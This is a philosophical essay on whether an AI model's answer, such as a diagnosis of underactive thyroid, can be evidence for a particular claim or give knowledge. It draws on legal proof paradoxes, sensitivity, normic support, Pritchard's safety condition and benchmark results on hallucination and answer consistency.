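Butlin and Viebahn discuss the possibility that people can use AI systems to generate "proxy assertions" on their behalf, which might fill this gap. Suppose a clinic sends the paragraph to the patient under its own name, having decided to stand by whatever the model produces. The clinic has then arguably told her that she has an underactive thyroid, even though no one there has read the sentence, so she has somebody to trust and to blame.

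Often it is less clear who is responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to an outcome, the people who most obviously caused it may not be the ones who made the decisions. A wrong diagnosis could come from the developer's training methods, the hospital's choice of system or the way the patient described her symptoms. Freiman leaves the division of responsibility to later work. Until someone settles it, the developer and the hospital may each refer the patient to the other.

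### Endorsement is not corroboration

Sparrow and Flenady respond to the testimony gap by arguing that a human being must vouch for the machine. To vouch for a claim is to accept responsibility for it, which is endorsement, and a person can do that with or without an independent check. Their demand therefore differs from the demand that a human expert confirm what an AI system produces. A doctor who skims the model's paragraph and approves it has endorsed the diagnosis without corroborating it. A laboratory analyser can corroborate the diagnosis by measuring the patient's hormones, but it cannot endorse it.

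They ask fairly little of the person who vouches. She must be suitably qualified and placed, which usually means that she belongs to a professional body or has a history of sound judgement. In most cases she also needs some way to tell whether the machine is working properly, but she need not be able to explain how it works. It may be enough that her peers respect her judgement and that she has observed the machine over time and found it reliable. An endocrinologist who had compared the model's diagnoses with the eventual findings in many past cases could vouch for it, and the patient could then rely on a diagnosis that no doctor had checked. This supports at most the weakest version of the argument's conclusion, in which experts test the system as a whole.

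Endorsement also creates problems that a separate check would not remove. If the diagnosis is wrong, the endocrinologist cannot discharge her responsibility by pointing to the machine's output, which would be an excuse and not a justification. Sparrow and Flenady worry that institutions will hold people responsible for outputs they never agreed to vouch for or could not have assessed. They also deny that technical experts alone should decide when vouching is acceptable. If a police force uses a system's predictions to justify arrests in a community it has historically over-policed, evidence that the system is reliable does not settle whether its use is justified. A community that has accepted a system's outputs may also later withdraw its acceptance, as judges may depart from precedent.

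A doctor's signature makes an AI system's diagnosis more likely to be correct if the doctor has both a reason to be careful and the means to notice mistakes. A doctor who must approve hundreds of paragraphs in an afternoon has a reason to be careful but not enough time to notice mistakes. Her signature gives the patient someone to complain to, but it may add almost nothing to the chance that the diagnosis is correct.

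### Whether premise 3 follows from premise 2

Premise 2 is probably true of current systems if trust requires a source that is accountable to the person who depends on it. Premise 3 is that, without trust, an AI system's statement is only a statistical indication, supported only by a general success rate. This does not follow from the absence of trust. Nobody can trust a thermometer in the relevant sense, but its reading of 38.2°C is high because this particular child is hot, just as Brandom's parrot squawks because of the red thing in front of it.

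Trust can also be present when the basis is merely statistical. A conscientious but overworked doctor might tell a patient that her thyroid is the problem, only because it usually is in people with her symptoms. Only that general frequency connects the doctor's statement to the state of this patient's thyroid. The doctor is still accountable for the statement, and the patient can feel betrayed if she learns how little went into it.

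Some of a model's output can support belief regardless of who or what wrote it. If the paragraph explains why feeling cold and tired fits an underactive thyroid, and names the hormones whose levels would confirm or rule it out, the patient can look up the explanation and ask for the test. She doesn't need to trust the source to use this part, just as no one would need to trust the source of a number that refuted the Collatz conjecture.

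A defender of premise 3 could appeal to Faulkner's claim that a hearer who withdraws her trust is left with the kind of reason she gets from a thermometer. But a thermometer reading is connected with the particular case, so the defender has to show that language models are worse than thermometers in this respect. Premise 2 does not support that claim, which is about how the models work. Pritchard's separate argument that models could too easily be wrong is more relevant, because it concerns how a model's answers relate to the facts. But Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they combine it with "independent epistemic support", and does not require that the support come from an expert.

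## How statistical indication differs from evidence

Ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. A prosecutor charges one of the hundred solely on the basis of that figure. He is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, yet many philosophers of law think a court should not convict him. Premise 4 of the argument for corroboration, that a statistical indication is not yet evidence for the particular claim, gets much of its appeal from cases like this.

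Butts (2020), in *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI*, applies the case to medicine. Stanford researchers were training a system to diagnose tuberculosis, and its diagnoses turned out to depend partly on the type of X-ray machine used. Butts imagines a doctor who tells a patient that she has tuberculosis because "Machine X" scanned her, and people scanned by Machine X are more likely to have the disease. Butts argues that this would be no basis for a diagnosis even if 99 per cent of them had it. The paper accepts that opaque systems can be accurate, and mentions one that outperformed a single doctor at diagnosing breast cancer. But nobody can tell whether an opaque system's correct answers depend on something like Machine X, so Butts would keep such systems out of medicine and law altogether.

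Butts wrongly explains the prison case by the difference between direct and circumstantial evidence. On this account, if someone sees Robert punch Willem, the chance that Robert hit him is 100 per cent, while Robert's presence in the yard makes it at most 99 per cent. But eyewitnesses make mistakes too, probably more often than one time in a hundred.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two lawsuits over harm caused by a bus. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70 per cent of the time identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, nobody saw whose bus it was, but the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. The probability that the bus was the company's is the same in both cases, but courts readily rely on the witness and will not usually find against the company on the basis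 of its market share alone.

The same contrast appears outside legal cases. Suppose a woman holds one ticket in a lottery of a million. The draw has taken place, but she hasn't heard the result. She can be almost certain that she has lost, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows it. Another woman, whose ticket had one chance in a thousand, reads the winning number in a newspaper and sees that it isn't hers. Newspapers occasionally print the wrong number, so suppose the chance that she has won is also one in a million. She does seem to know that she has lost. Lewis Ross, who writes on legal proof, notes that psychologists have confirmed experimentally that people make these judgements, and that they call the pattern the Wells effect.

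### What the odds leave out

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suspects that people find statistical evidence inadequate because it lacks a causal connection to the event in question. In her example, a taxi weaving across the road forces Mrs Smith into a parked car. She could not see the taxi's colour, but Red Cab operated six in ten of the cabs in town that night. A witness's statement that the taxi looked red would be evidence against Red Cab, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also be evidence, because it would explain the accident. So would the crash of a red cab with a drunk driver four blocks further on, because his drunkenness would explain both crashes. Red Cab's share of the taxis neither caused the accident nor resulted from it, and the two have no common cause.

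The connection must also be with the right fact. Mrs Smith's testimony that she saw a taxi is evidence that a taxi came at her, but not that a red one did, because the taxi's color had nothing to do with its looking like a taxi. In Thomson's view, statistics can also be causally connected with a particular case. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant. That shared cause would connect the figures with his case.

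Enoch and colleagues reject the causal theory of knowledge that they find in Thomson's discussion, and appeal instead to what people would have believed if the facts had been different. They call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the second woman's ticket had won, the newspaper would most probably have printed her number, and she would not believe that she had lost. If the first woman's ticket had won, she would still believe that she had lost, because the odds would have been the same. Similarly, the Blue Bus Company would still own 70 per cent of the buses if another company's bus had caused the harm.

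Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), argues that sensitivity doesn't correctly separate the evidence a court may rely on from the evidence it may not. Suppose the bus did belong to Blue Bus, but the witness had a grudge and would have blamed the company whatever she saw. Her testimony is insensitive, yet a court that doesn't know about the grudge may rely on it. Smith also imagines a riot in which a hundred people carry televisions out of a shop and only one of them has paid. The police stop Joe, who is carrying one. Suppose he stole it on impulse when he saw others looting. If he hadn't stolen it, he would have left with nothing, so the evidence against him is sensitive to his guilt. A court still shouldn't convict him on the basis that 99 of the 100 people were stealing. If Joe is the one who paid, the same evidence is insensitive, so a court would need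 to know whether he is guilty before it could apply the test.

Smith proposes a different condition, normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given that evidence, the claim's falsehood would need more explanation than its truth. If the witness is wrong about the bus, there must be some explanation. Perhaps she lied or hallucinated, or another company's bus carried the Blue Bus logo. If the only evidence is the market share, the bus could have belonged to another company without further explanation. Likewise, the man on trial could just happen to be the one prisoner who held back.

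This account has awkward consequences. Suppose the police run DNA from a crime scene through a database and find a match with a man who has no other known link to the crime. Smith thinks the match may lack normic support even if the odds against a coincidence are enormous, because two people can share a DNA profile by chance. Di Bello replies in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if Smith is right, virtually no other evidence used at trials has normic support either. One might think so because a witness can pick out an innocent man who happens to look like the robber. Smith also accepts that a normically supported claim can be improbable. So many things can distort an eyewitness's report that one of them may well have done so, even if each would explain the error. Smith therefore allows courts to require high probability as well as normic support.

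Achinstein's definition of potential evidence, which requires both a high probability and a probable explanatory connection, also has this double form. Álvarez and Espinosa describe how Faulkner applies it to testimony. The evidence *e* is that the hearer trusts the speaker, and the background *b* is what she accepts about social norms in trusting him. Given these, it must be very likely both that his statement is true and that an explanatory connection holds between her trust and its truth. In the patient's case, the connection is presumably that her dependence on the doctor helps explain why the doctor told her something true, not that her trust explains the state of her thyroid.

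The definition does not mention trust. Faulkner uses trust as *e*, but other facts can also serve as *e*, including the fact that a language model generated a certain paragraph. Achinstein's test then requires a probable explanatory connection between the paragraph and the patient's thyroid, which depends on how the paragraph was produced. It is also not obvious that the test excludes bare odds, since one could say that the first woman's ticket lost because nearly a million others were in the draw.

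### What a model's answer depends on

Suppose someone asks a language model whether ticket 48213 won last night's lottery. If the model cannot search the web, it has no information about the draw. If it answers "No, that ticket did not win", the answer will almost certainly be true, but only the odds support it. If the same model, with no change in its training, first finds the published result and compares the numbers, its answer has the same kind of support as the newspaper reader's belief. If the ticket had won, the web page would have shown a different number, and the model would most probably have answered differently. If the answer is still wrong, the error needs an explanation, such as a misprint or a result from the wrong week.

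The patient's diagnosis can vary in the same way. Suppose she types only that she is tired and cold, and the model generates the diagnosis that most often goes with those complaints in medical writing. The accounts now disagree:

- **Causal connection.** An underactive thyroid would shape the answer through her complaints, so Thomson's condition is met, though only weakly, because iron deficiency causes the same complaints.
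- **Sensitivity.** The result depends on what is wrong with her, as it did with Joe. If her thyroid is underactive, then with a healthy one she would probably have felt well and typed nothing. If she is short of iron, the model's answer is wrong and would have been the same anyway.
- **Normic support.** There is none. Plenty of tired people have healthy thyroids, and nobody would look for a special explanation if she were one of them.

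Suppose she also types in her abnormal blood results. On all the accounts, the answer is then more than a bare statistic. If her thyroid had been healthy, her results would most probably have been different, and a competent model would have given a different answer. If her thyroid turns out to be healthy, the error needs an explanation, such as the laboratory mixing up two samples or her copying the figures wrongly.

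A user can test whether the diagnosis depended on her blood results by replacing the hormone levels with normal ones, leaving the rest of the text alone and running the program again. Nobody can do this with a witness. If the diagnosis stays the same, the blood results probably made no difference, and the model was repeating what is usually true of tired people. If it changes, the answer depended on the figures she typed, but the laboratory would still have to confirm that those figures matched the hormone levels in her blood.

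Retrieved documents help only if they bear on the right fact, as Mrs Smith's testimony does. A clinical guideline supports the general claim that an underactive thyroid makes people tired, but it is no more evidence about the patient's own thyroid than the market share is about one particular bus. Her laboratory record, by contrast, is evidence about her own thyroid.

Many language models resemble a lottery in that they choose each word fragment partly at random, so the same text can produce different answers on different runs. If a model gives a diagnosis of underactive thyroid in eight runs out of ten and iron deficiency in the other two, the diagnosis the patient reads depends partly on chance. A wrong answer might then need no explanation other than chance. Developers can reduce this effect by making the model always choose the most probable fragment, or by running it many times and comparing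 the results, but neither method removes errors that the model makes on every run.

Thomson's account also allows a finer distinction about Machine X than Butts draws. Suppose doctors chose Machine X for patients who already looked seriously ill. The patient's tuberculosis would then help explain why Machine X scanned her, so the type of machine would be causally connected with her disease. There would be no such connection if Machine X was just in a hospital that treated many tuberculosis patients, and she was there with a broken wrist. The system's developers would have to find out why the correlation existed before they could say which kind of support it gave.

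The word "statistical" can therefore describe either how a language model acquired its abilities or the support that one of its answers gives to a claim. A model trained entirely by statistical methods can still produce an answer that depends on the patient's own hormone levels, just as a doctor who learned from thousands of past cases can respond to the case in front of her.

Measuring a source's error rate does not make its reports purely statistical. Smith points out that researchers could attach a probability to an eyewitness's report, and it would still be an eyewitness's report. Ross observes that any evidence can be assessed probabilistically, and that writers on the subject lack a clear account of what makes some of it statistical, which causes part of the confusion.

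Premise 3 is therefore true of some AI answers but false as a general claim about AI systems. Butts is right that a reader often cannot tell which kind of answer she has, because an answer that doesn't depend on her blood results may look just like one that does. That is a reason to find out what the answer depends on. The reader would not learn this from an expert's separate diagnosis, though the diagnosis might make the question less urgent.

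### Whether any rise in probability is enough

Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by a fixed rule, see no need for a special connection. On their view, a report is evidence for a claim if its likelihood ratio is above 1, which means that the report is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is to multiply the odds by this ratio. Suppose one in ten people with the patient's symptoms has an underactive thyroid, which makes the odds 1 to 9. Suppose also that the model names the condition for 80 per cent of those who have it and 10 per cent of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is then 8, and the calculation takes one line:

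1/9 × 0.80/0.10 = 8/9

The answer has raised the probability from 10 per cent to about 47 per cent (odds of 8 to 9), so it is evidence in the broad sense. But she is still slightly more likely not to have the condition. So even someone who rejects premise 4 can think that she should have a blood test before starting treatment.

By the same standard, the figure in the prison case is strong evidence. Suppose the prison holds 1,000 people, and only the hundred in the yard could have taken part. Every rioter was in the yard, but only one of the 901 prisoners who did not riot was there. The likelihood ratio for being in the yard is therefore 901. Within the yard, however, it is 1, because the innocent man was there too. Perhaps the charge seems arbitrary because the evidence narrows the suspects to a hundred but gives no reason to choose one over another.

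A model that diagnoses thyroid disease in everyone who reports feeling tired and cold is in a similar position. Its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 among these patients, so a doctor who already knows how common the disease is among them learns nothing from it. A model whose answers vary with the blood results can have a much higher ratio. A high ratio comes close to what Enoch and colleagues want from sensitivity, because it requires the report to be much less probable when the claim is false than when it is true.

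The figures of 80 and 10 per cent in the calculation would have to come from testing the model on many patients. According to premise 4, such success rates cannot support a particular claim. But if the model's answers depend on each patient's data, its success rate also measures how strongly an individual answer supports the diagnosis.

A defender of premise 4 can still say that belief needs more than a high probability. The woman with one ticket in a million may sensibly bet that she has lost, but she doesn't know it. Enoch and colleagues accept this division between belief and action, and give the example of avoiding a delicatessen's sandwiches because of its poor record. On this view, the odds alone can justify what the patient does without justifying the belief that her thyroid is underactive. They might justify a blood test, for instance, which is cheap and carries little risk.

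### Hypothesis or evidence

*Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?* (Khosrowi and Finn, 2025) raises a similar question about archaeology. The system IberianVoxel reconstructs broken Iberian pots as three-dimensional models, which archaeologists rated between good and very good. Khosrowi and Finn imagine a more capable successor, AlphaPot, that accurately restores broken pots whose original shape researchers already know. Archaeologists then use it on a pot whose missing pieces nobody has found. The reconstruction might be only a hypothesis, which gives them a reason to look for evidence, or it might itself be evidence, which they could use to argue that two communities traded with each other.

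Khosrowi and Finn do not think a sharp line separates statistical indication from evidence. A hypothesis may begin with no support, or with enough for researchers to draw further conclusions from it. They argue that the reconstruction is at least higher-order evidence, which is evidence that other evidence for a claim exists. They take the term from the philosopher Wendy Parker's work on computer simulation. A climate simulation works out the consequences of equations and measurements that its builders supplied, but it can still give new knowledge to people who lack that information or don't understand what follows from it.

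The patient is in this position. She knows that she is tired and cold, but not what this suggests about her thyroid. She can learn that medical writing connects these symptoms with thyroid disease even from a model that gives everyone with her complaints the same answer. That answer adds to her evidence, though not to the doctor's. Whether something is evidence therefore depends partly on what its recipient already knows, and premise 4 leaves this out.

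Khosrowi and Finn also consider a bolder claim, that generative systems can produce new "synthetic" evidence. Nobody has written down equations for the shapes of Iberian pots, so AlphaPot's developers could not have built them in. The system has to extract the regularities from scans, and may find some that no archaeologist could. Khosrowi and Finn accept the objection that this information was in the scans all along if patterns exist whether or not anyone recognises them. But they argue that a generative system may create a pattern if patterns come into existence only when an agent works out a way to represent the data.

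An archaeologist could reasonably leave that question open, since the reconstruction is equally accurate whichever view of patterns is right. The more important question is which parts of the reconstruction depend on this pot. The curve of the surviving rim may determine the width of the missing side quite closely, but the decoration painted there may only be what such pots usually had. If this potter had painted something unusual, AlphaPot would probably have generated the usual design anyway. A single output can therefore contain a well-supported claim about the shape and only a statistical indication of the decoration. Khosrowi and Finn limit their argument to historical research for now, and expect researchers to interpret synthetic evidence like any other kind.

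### Belief and blame

The prison case may not be a good guide to the patient's, because a conviction does more than record a belief. Enoch and colleagues ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children to live under. One convicts only on evidence that can give knowledge, while the other doesn't require this but convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge. They think the law should be wary of statistical evidence because of its effect on incentives instead. Suppose John is deciding whether to buy a ticket for a stadium event that nearly everyone else is entering without paying. If courts convict on the percentage alone, they will convict him whether he pays or not, so the law gives him almost no reason to pay.

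This argument gives the patient no reason to disregard bare statistics, because a thyroid does not respond to incentives. In a later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, Enoch and colleagues repeat that their account of knowledge could not by itself justify the legal practice. The legal scholar Ho is more sympathetic to epistemology and argues that a judge must decide whether the evidence would justify a belief in guilt. But Ho adds that a full account of conviction also needs practical reasoning and political morality, neither of which has an obvious counterpart in a diagnosis.

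Smith thinks that belief alone can wrong someone. On this view, a person who concludes that Joe is a thief because 99 of the 100 televisions were stolen does Joe an injustice, even if he never mentions it. That is plausible for theft, because the belief is an accusation, but concluding that a patient's thyroid is underactive doesn't accuse her of anything. Enoch and colleagues consider the observation that people willingly rely on statistics in medical diagnosis. They reply that this shows only what people are willing to act on, and that it would still be odd to say that they know the diagnosis. The lottery supports their reply, because people are reluctant to say they know a ticket will lose, even though no one is being blamed. That reluctance therefore does not depend on blame, but the sense of injustice probably does.

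The patient may have a different complaint, about how the model presents its answer. Thomson imagines that Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery. Alfred tells him, "I know you are going to lose", and suggests that he throw the tickets away. Bert assumes that Alfred has inside information. If Bert later learns that Alfred relied only on the odds, he can complain even if his tickets lost, because he already knew the odds. Thomson argues that the speaker must be surer of having a guarantee as the hearer's loss from relying on a false statement grows relative to his loss from ignoring a true one.

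When a model generates "You have an underactive thyroid" from two symptoms, the sentence implies stronger grounds than the model has. "These symptoms often come from an underactive thyroid, and a blood test would show whether yours do" would not mislead the user in this way.

Some medical decisions are closer to a trial. A patient who loses a place on a treatment list because of a low score might well demand a reason that concerns her and not just people like her. *Data-driven decisions about individual patients* (2023) argues that a certain type of medical AI relies on purely statistical evidence, and questions whether such devices should be used to allocate health resources. If the argument is sound, both common types of AI and medicine's general use of statistics need to be radically rethought.

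*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* raises the related concern that the data behind AI risk projections are often too abstract or too varied to prove anything about an individual. Each patient belongs to many groups with different rates of disease, and the choice of group can change her score. Enoch and colleagues point out that witnesses present the same difficulty, because a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time in general may do much worse at night. They also suggest that some decisions about allocating resources give no initial reason to be suspicious of statistics.

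Whether the argument about medical AI applies to a device depends on what information the device uses. A device that ranks patients by age and postcode gives two people of the same age on the same street the same score, even if their hearts are very different. If a device instead uses a scan to measure how well each patient's heart pumps, a change in the heart can change the score. Only the first device resembles the case against the prisoner, although both may report their results as percentages.

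## Whether an accurate source can still fail to give knowledge

Suppose a language model takes the patient's hormone levels into account and gives the correct diagnosis, so that its answer depends on her thyroid and not just on the odds. Pritchard would still deny that she knows the diagnosis if she believes it only because the model produced it. He grants that generative AI is usually accurate, but argues that its answers could too easily have been wrong.

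### The parachute that nearly fails

Pritchard calls an outcome safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. A thrill seeker who dangles from the edge of a penthouse may survive, but his survival is not safe because he would die if he lost his grip. His survival is safe if he sits in the lounge watching television instead, because he would fall only if something far stranger happened.

Pritchard uses "reliable" to mean only having a high success rate, so a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time is reliable. But if a design flaw means that every time someone pulls the cord, the parachute comes close to not opening, then its opening is never safe, and Pritchard thinks nobody should trust it. A batch of a hundred parachutes in which 99 are sturdy and one pack is empty has the same success rate, but a skydiver wearing a sturdy one can count on it.

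According to Pritchard, skydivers carry a reserve parachute because it makes a failure of both hard to bring about, not because the main one often fails. But a reserve also raises the success rate, so the example doesn't separate safety from reliability. If each parachute opens 99 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail only once in 10,000 jumps. It also isn't obvious that safety should come first when the two conflict. A skydiver who had to choose between the flawed parachute and a random pack from a batch in which two in every hundred are empty should take the flawed parachute, because she is half as likely to die using it.

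A better reason to worry about near misses is that conditions may change. The figure of 99 per cent came from past jumps, and if every one of them was a close call, a damp day or a slightly careless packer might lower it sharply. The sturdy parachutes would cope with both. Safety therefore matters in practice when conditions are likely to differ from those under which the success rate was measured.

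### From unsafe answers to a lack of knowledge

A belief is safe if, formed in the same way, it could not easily have been false. In the lottery case, the belief based on the odds is unsafe, since a few balls falling differently would have made it false. The newspaper reader's belief is safe because respected newspapers take great care to print the right numbers. Sensitivity and normic support also favour the newspaper reader, but for different reasons. Pritchard asks doubters to imagine that someone they know tears up their ticket purely because of the odds. The doubters would be appalled and would say the person didn't know the ticket had lost.

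The argument about AI then runs as follows:

1. Knowledge requires a safe belief.
2. A person who trusts a source believes something only because it came from that source, so her belief is safe only if the source could not easily have been wrong.
3. Generative AI could easily be wrong.
4. So a person who trusts generative AI does not gain knowledge by doing so.

Pritchard's main support for step 3 is hallucination, in which a model generates a false statement that looks like fact, sometimes backed by invented references. Pritchard thinks human experts' errors are of a different kind. An honest expert who gets confused is still trying to be accurate, and a dishonest one is saying what she believes to be false. A hallucinating model is doing neither, which Pritchard calls "epistemic indifference," a term borrowed from Johan Fredrikzon. Training makes accurate answers the default, but a model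 indifferent to the truth will also easily produce false ones, in surprising ways.

Indifference can't be the whole explanation, though. A good thermometer is indifferent to the truth but could not easily be wrong about a fever, and a conscientious doctor could easily be wrong at the end of a night shift. Nor is it enough that models sometimes hallucinate, since an invented court case does not show that the same model came close to a mistake about the patient's thyroid. Step 3 depends on how a model's errors are distributed, and newer tests give a better idea of this than the works Pritchard cites on hallucination, which date from 2025 or earlier.

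### Which right answers a model repeats

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, put 544 questions that most people find easy to 18 models. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The researchers ran every question six times on each model, then estimated how often a model would be right on a single try and how often it would be right on all sixteen tries at a family, four per question. The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on single tries but averaged only 86 per cent on the stricter measure.

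The arithmetic behind that drop is more favourable to the models than the comparison with the flawed parachute suggests. If every answer had its own 3 per cent chance of being wrong, a model would get sixteen in a row right only about 61 per cent of the time. The real figure is much higher because the best models repeatedly get the same few questions wrong and get most of the others right every time.

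The strongest of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries and right on all four tries for 97.5 per cent of questions. So when it gets one of these questions right, it would almost always do so again. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, was right on 69 per cent of single tries but right on all four for only 53 per cent of questions, so many of its right answers could easily have been wrong. In 42 of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the response worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

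Besides asking the same question again, the patient could easily have worded it differently or had a slightly different history. Among the twelve best models, most families of four questions with any failure had just one troublesome question, and the models got the other three right on every run. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. If "formed in the same way" covers similar questions as well as the one the patient typed, a right answer may be less safe than repeating the same question would suggest.

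Some features of the test make models look worse than they would in ordinary use. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. They also counted a refusal as a failure, although a refusal doesn't give anyone a false belief. Counting every response without an answer as correct would raise the strict score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 63 to 67 per cent.

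About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. A patient avoids that problem if she types in her blood results, but may not if she uploads a photograph of the lab printout. Even with typed results, a model can answer the familiar version of a question and miss a changed detail. This type of error accounted for 8 per cent of wrong answers, and it is worrying in a diagnosis if the patient's history contains one unusual fact.

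### What the guessing figures mean

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests factual recall in fields such as health, law and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and admissions of not knowing. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it lacks the right answer.

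The differences between models are large. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. A few weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. This does not mean that 59 per cent of Astra's answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly, which leaves 42 per cent. It gave a wrong answer to 11 per cent of those, so it was wrong on fewer than 5 per cent of all the questions:

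0.11 × 42% ≈ 4.6%

A model can be more accurate than its rivals and still mislead people more often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79 per cent. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it must have been wrong on about 12 per cent of the questions. On a random question from this test, Fable would be more likely than Carbon to give a right answer, and also more likely to give a wrong one.

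Guessing also matters to Pritchard's argument because the test counts lucky guesses as correct answers. A lucky guess could easily have been wrong, but it looks like any other answer. So if two models have the same accuracy, the one that more readily answers "I don't know" probably has more safe answers among its correct ones.

These figures also change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the original test, the two most accurate models each answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly, with rates of 64 and 81 per cent. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the old and new scores are not directly comparable.

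With so much variation, "generative AI" is too broad a category for step 3. If the patient's method is to accept whatever any AI system produces, her beliefs are unsafe, but so are those of someone who accepts whatever any person tells her. If her method is to accept only one careful model's output about common causes of tiredness, her beliefs may well be safe. How reliable or safe a method is depends on how narrowly one describes it, and there may be no single correct description. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

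Even the reasoning effort a user selects can matter. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35 per cent on Kelly and colleagues' sixteen-answer measure at low effort and 68 per cent at the highest. The researchers gave the models no search tools, and the Artificial Analysis figures concern recall, so neither set of results shows how safe a model's answers are when it can look things up.

### When people can contain hallucinations

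A source that sometimes makes serious errors is easier to use if its users know when to expect them. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, reserves the term "corrosive hallucination" for errors that both disrupt reasoning and resist anticipation. An error disrupts reasoning if it changes what someone concludes and is not a deliberate simplification, such as a frictionless plane. It resists anticipation if nobody has a systematic way to tell when it is more likely. For instance, some image-generating systems in medicine have added a fracture-like line to an unbroken bone. If a hospital found that this happened only with underexposed scans, it could ignore apparent fractures in those scans and rely on the rest.

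Rathkopf accepts that a model with complex outputs will sometimes hallucinate, because its training data cover only a tiny fraction of what it could produce. But corrosive hallucinations are avoidable, and two scientific systems illustrate how:

- **AlphaFold 3** predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. During training, its developers penalised structures that physics rules out, such as those with atoms too close together. The system also gives each part of a structure a confidence score, which has closely tracked the results of later experiments. It draws the doubtful parts as loose, noodle-like strands, so biologists know not to read much into them.
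- **GenCast** forecasts the weather. It produces many forecasts from different random seeds, and meteorologists treat wide disagreement between them as a warning. In evaluations, the spread of the forecasts closely matched the size of the actual errors.

The philosopher Eamon Duede holds that AI systems of this kind only suggest hypotheses, which scientists must test before believing. His view is close to premise 3 of the argument for corroboration. Rathkopf replies that a biologist who takes a high-confidence AlphaFold structure to be roughly right has partial justification before anyone runs the experiment. Rathkopf writes about reliability, not safety, but screening out low-confidence predictions can help with both. A biologist who believes only the high-confidence parts uses a narrower method than one who believes everything, and that method could less easily produce a false belief.

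It is unclear how far this applies to language models, and Rathkopf is agnostic about general-purpose systems. No law of physics rules out a wrong diagnosis the way one rules out overlapping atoms, and a language model's expressions of doubt are no substitute for a tested confidence score. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models hedged in 39 per cent of the failures examined, against 14 per cent for Google's and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. But they did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so a reader can't yet treat a hedge as a sign of error.

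People may also be able to rely on a source that could easily be wrong if they believe only that its prediction is likely. Skiers, for example, already plan their days with a forecasting service that uses GenCast. If the forecast gives a 70 per cent chance of snow, the belief that it will snow is unsafe, but the belief that snow is likely may be safe. Pritchard says reliance is appropriate only when the outcome is safe. That seems too strict if it means skiers should ignore the forecast. Similarly, the patient could know that she probably has an underactive thyroid without knowing that she has one.

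### Whether people are any safer

If safety is the standard, human testimony has to meet it too. Kelly and colleagues gave each of their original questions to four people, who worked with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. On the questions in the final test, people were right 91 per cent of the time, which is below the best models' scores on single tries. Even that figure overstates their accuracy, because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people got right. Across all 315 candidate questions, people were right 80 per cent of the time.

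Some of the mistakes resembled a model's. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. They were presumably trying to be accurate, as Pritchard says honest informants do, but that would not have helped a reader of their answers.

These results do not show that the patient's doctor is no safer than the model. Pritchard's comparison is with experts answering questions in their own field, which the participants were not, and no participant was asked the same question several times. People and models also struggled with different tasks. Reading text in pictures, for example, was among the easiest for people and among the hardest for models. The results do show that good intentions are a poor substitute for evidence of safety. To conclude that the patient can learn her diagnosis from the doctor's word but not from the model's, one would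 have to show that the doctor could less easily be wrong about thyroids, which may be true but doesn't follow from the nature of generative AI.

### What a check must do to make a belief safe

Pritchard thinks a person who watches for hallucinations and checks what a model produces can have a safe belief. But a check makes a belief safe only if it would have given a different result in the situations where the model could easily have been wrong. A doctor who approves any fluent paragraph would also have approved a wrong one, so her approval makes the belief no safer.

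Running the model again is a better check, but it catches only errors that the model makes on some runs and not others. Averaged over all the models, these errors accounted for roughly half of the shortfall on Kelly and colleagues' strict measure, and they are rarer in the most consistent models. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9 per cent of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5 per cent right all four times, so a user who asked it again would discover hardly any of its mistakes. Asking another company's model would not have helped much with the spatial question that 15 of the 18 models failed.

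The check must also address the part of the answer that is in doubt. If the model cites a clinical guideline, the patient can check whether the guideline exists and supports what the model attributes to it. This can expose an invented reference, but not a misreading of her hormone levels. To detect a misreading, someone has to compare the figures in the model's answer with the laboratory's record, which takes care and access to the record but no medical training.

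She must also be willing to change her mind. Suppose she orders a new blood test but has already decided to believe the model whatever the test shows. The test confirms the diagnosis and her belief is true, but she would have believed it even if the test had come back normal. The check makes her belief safe only if she would have given it up after an unfavourable result.

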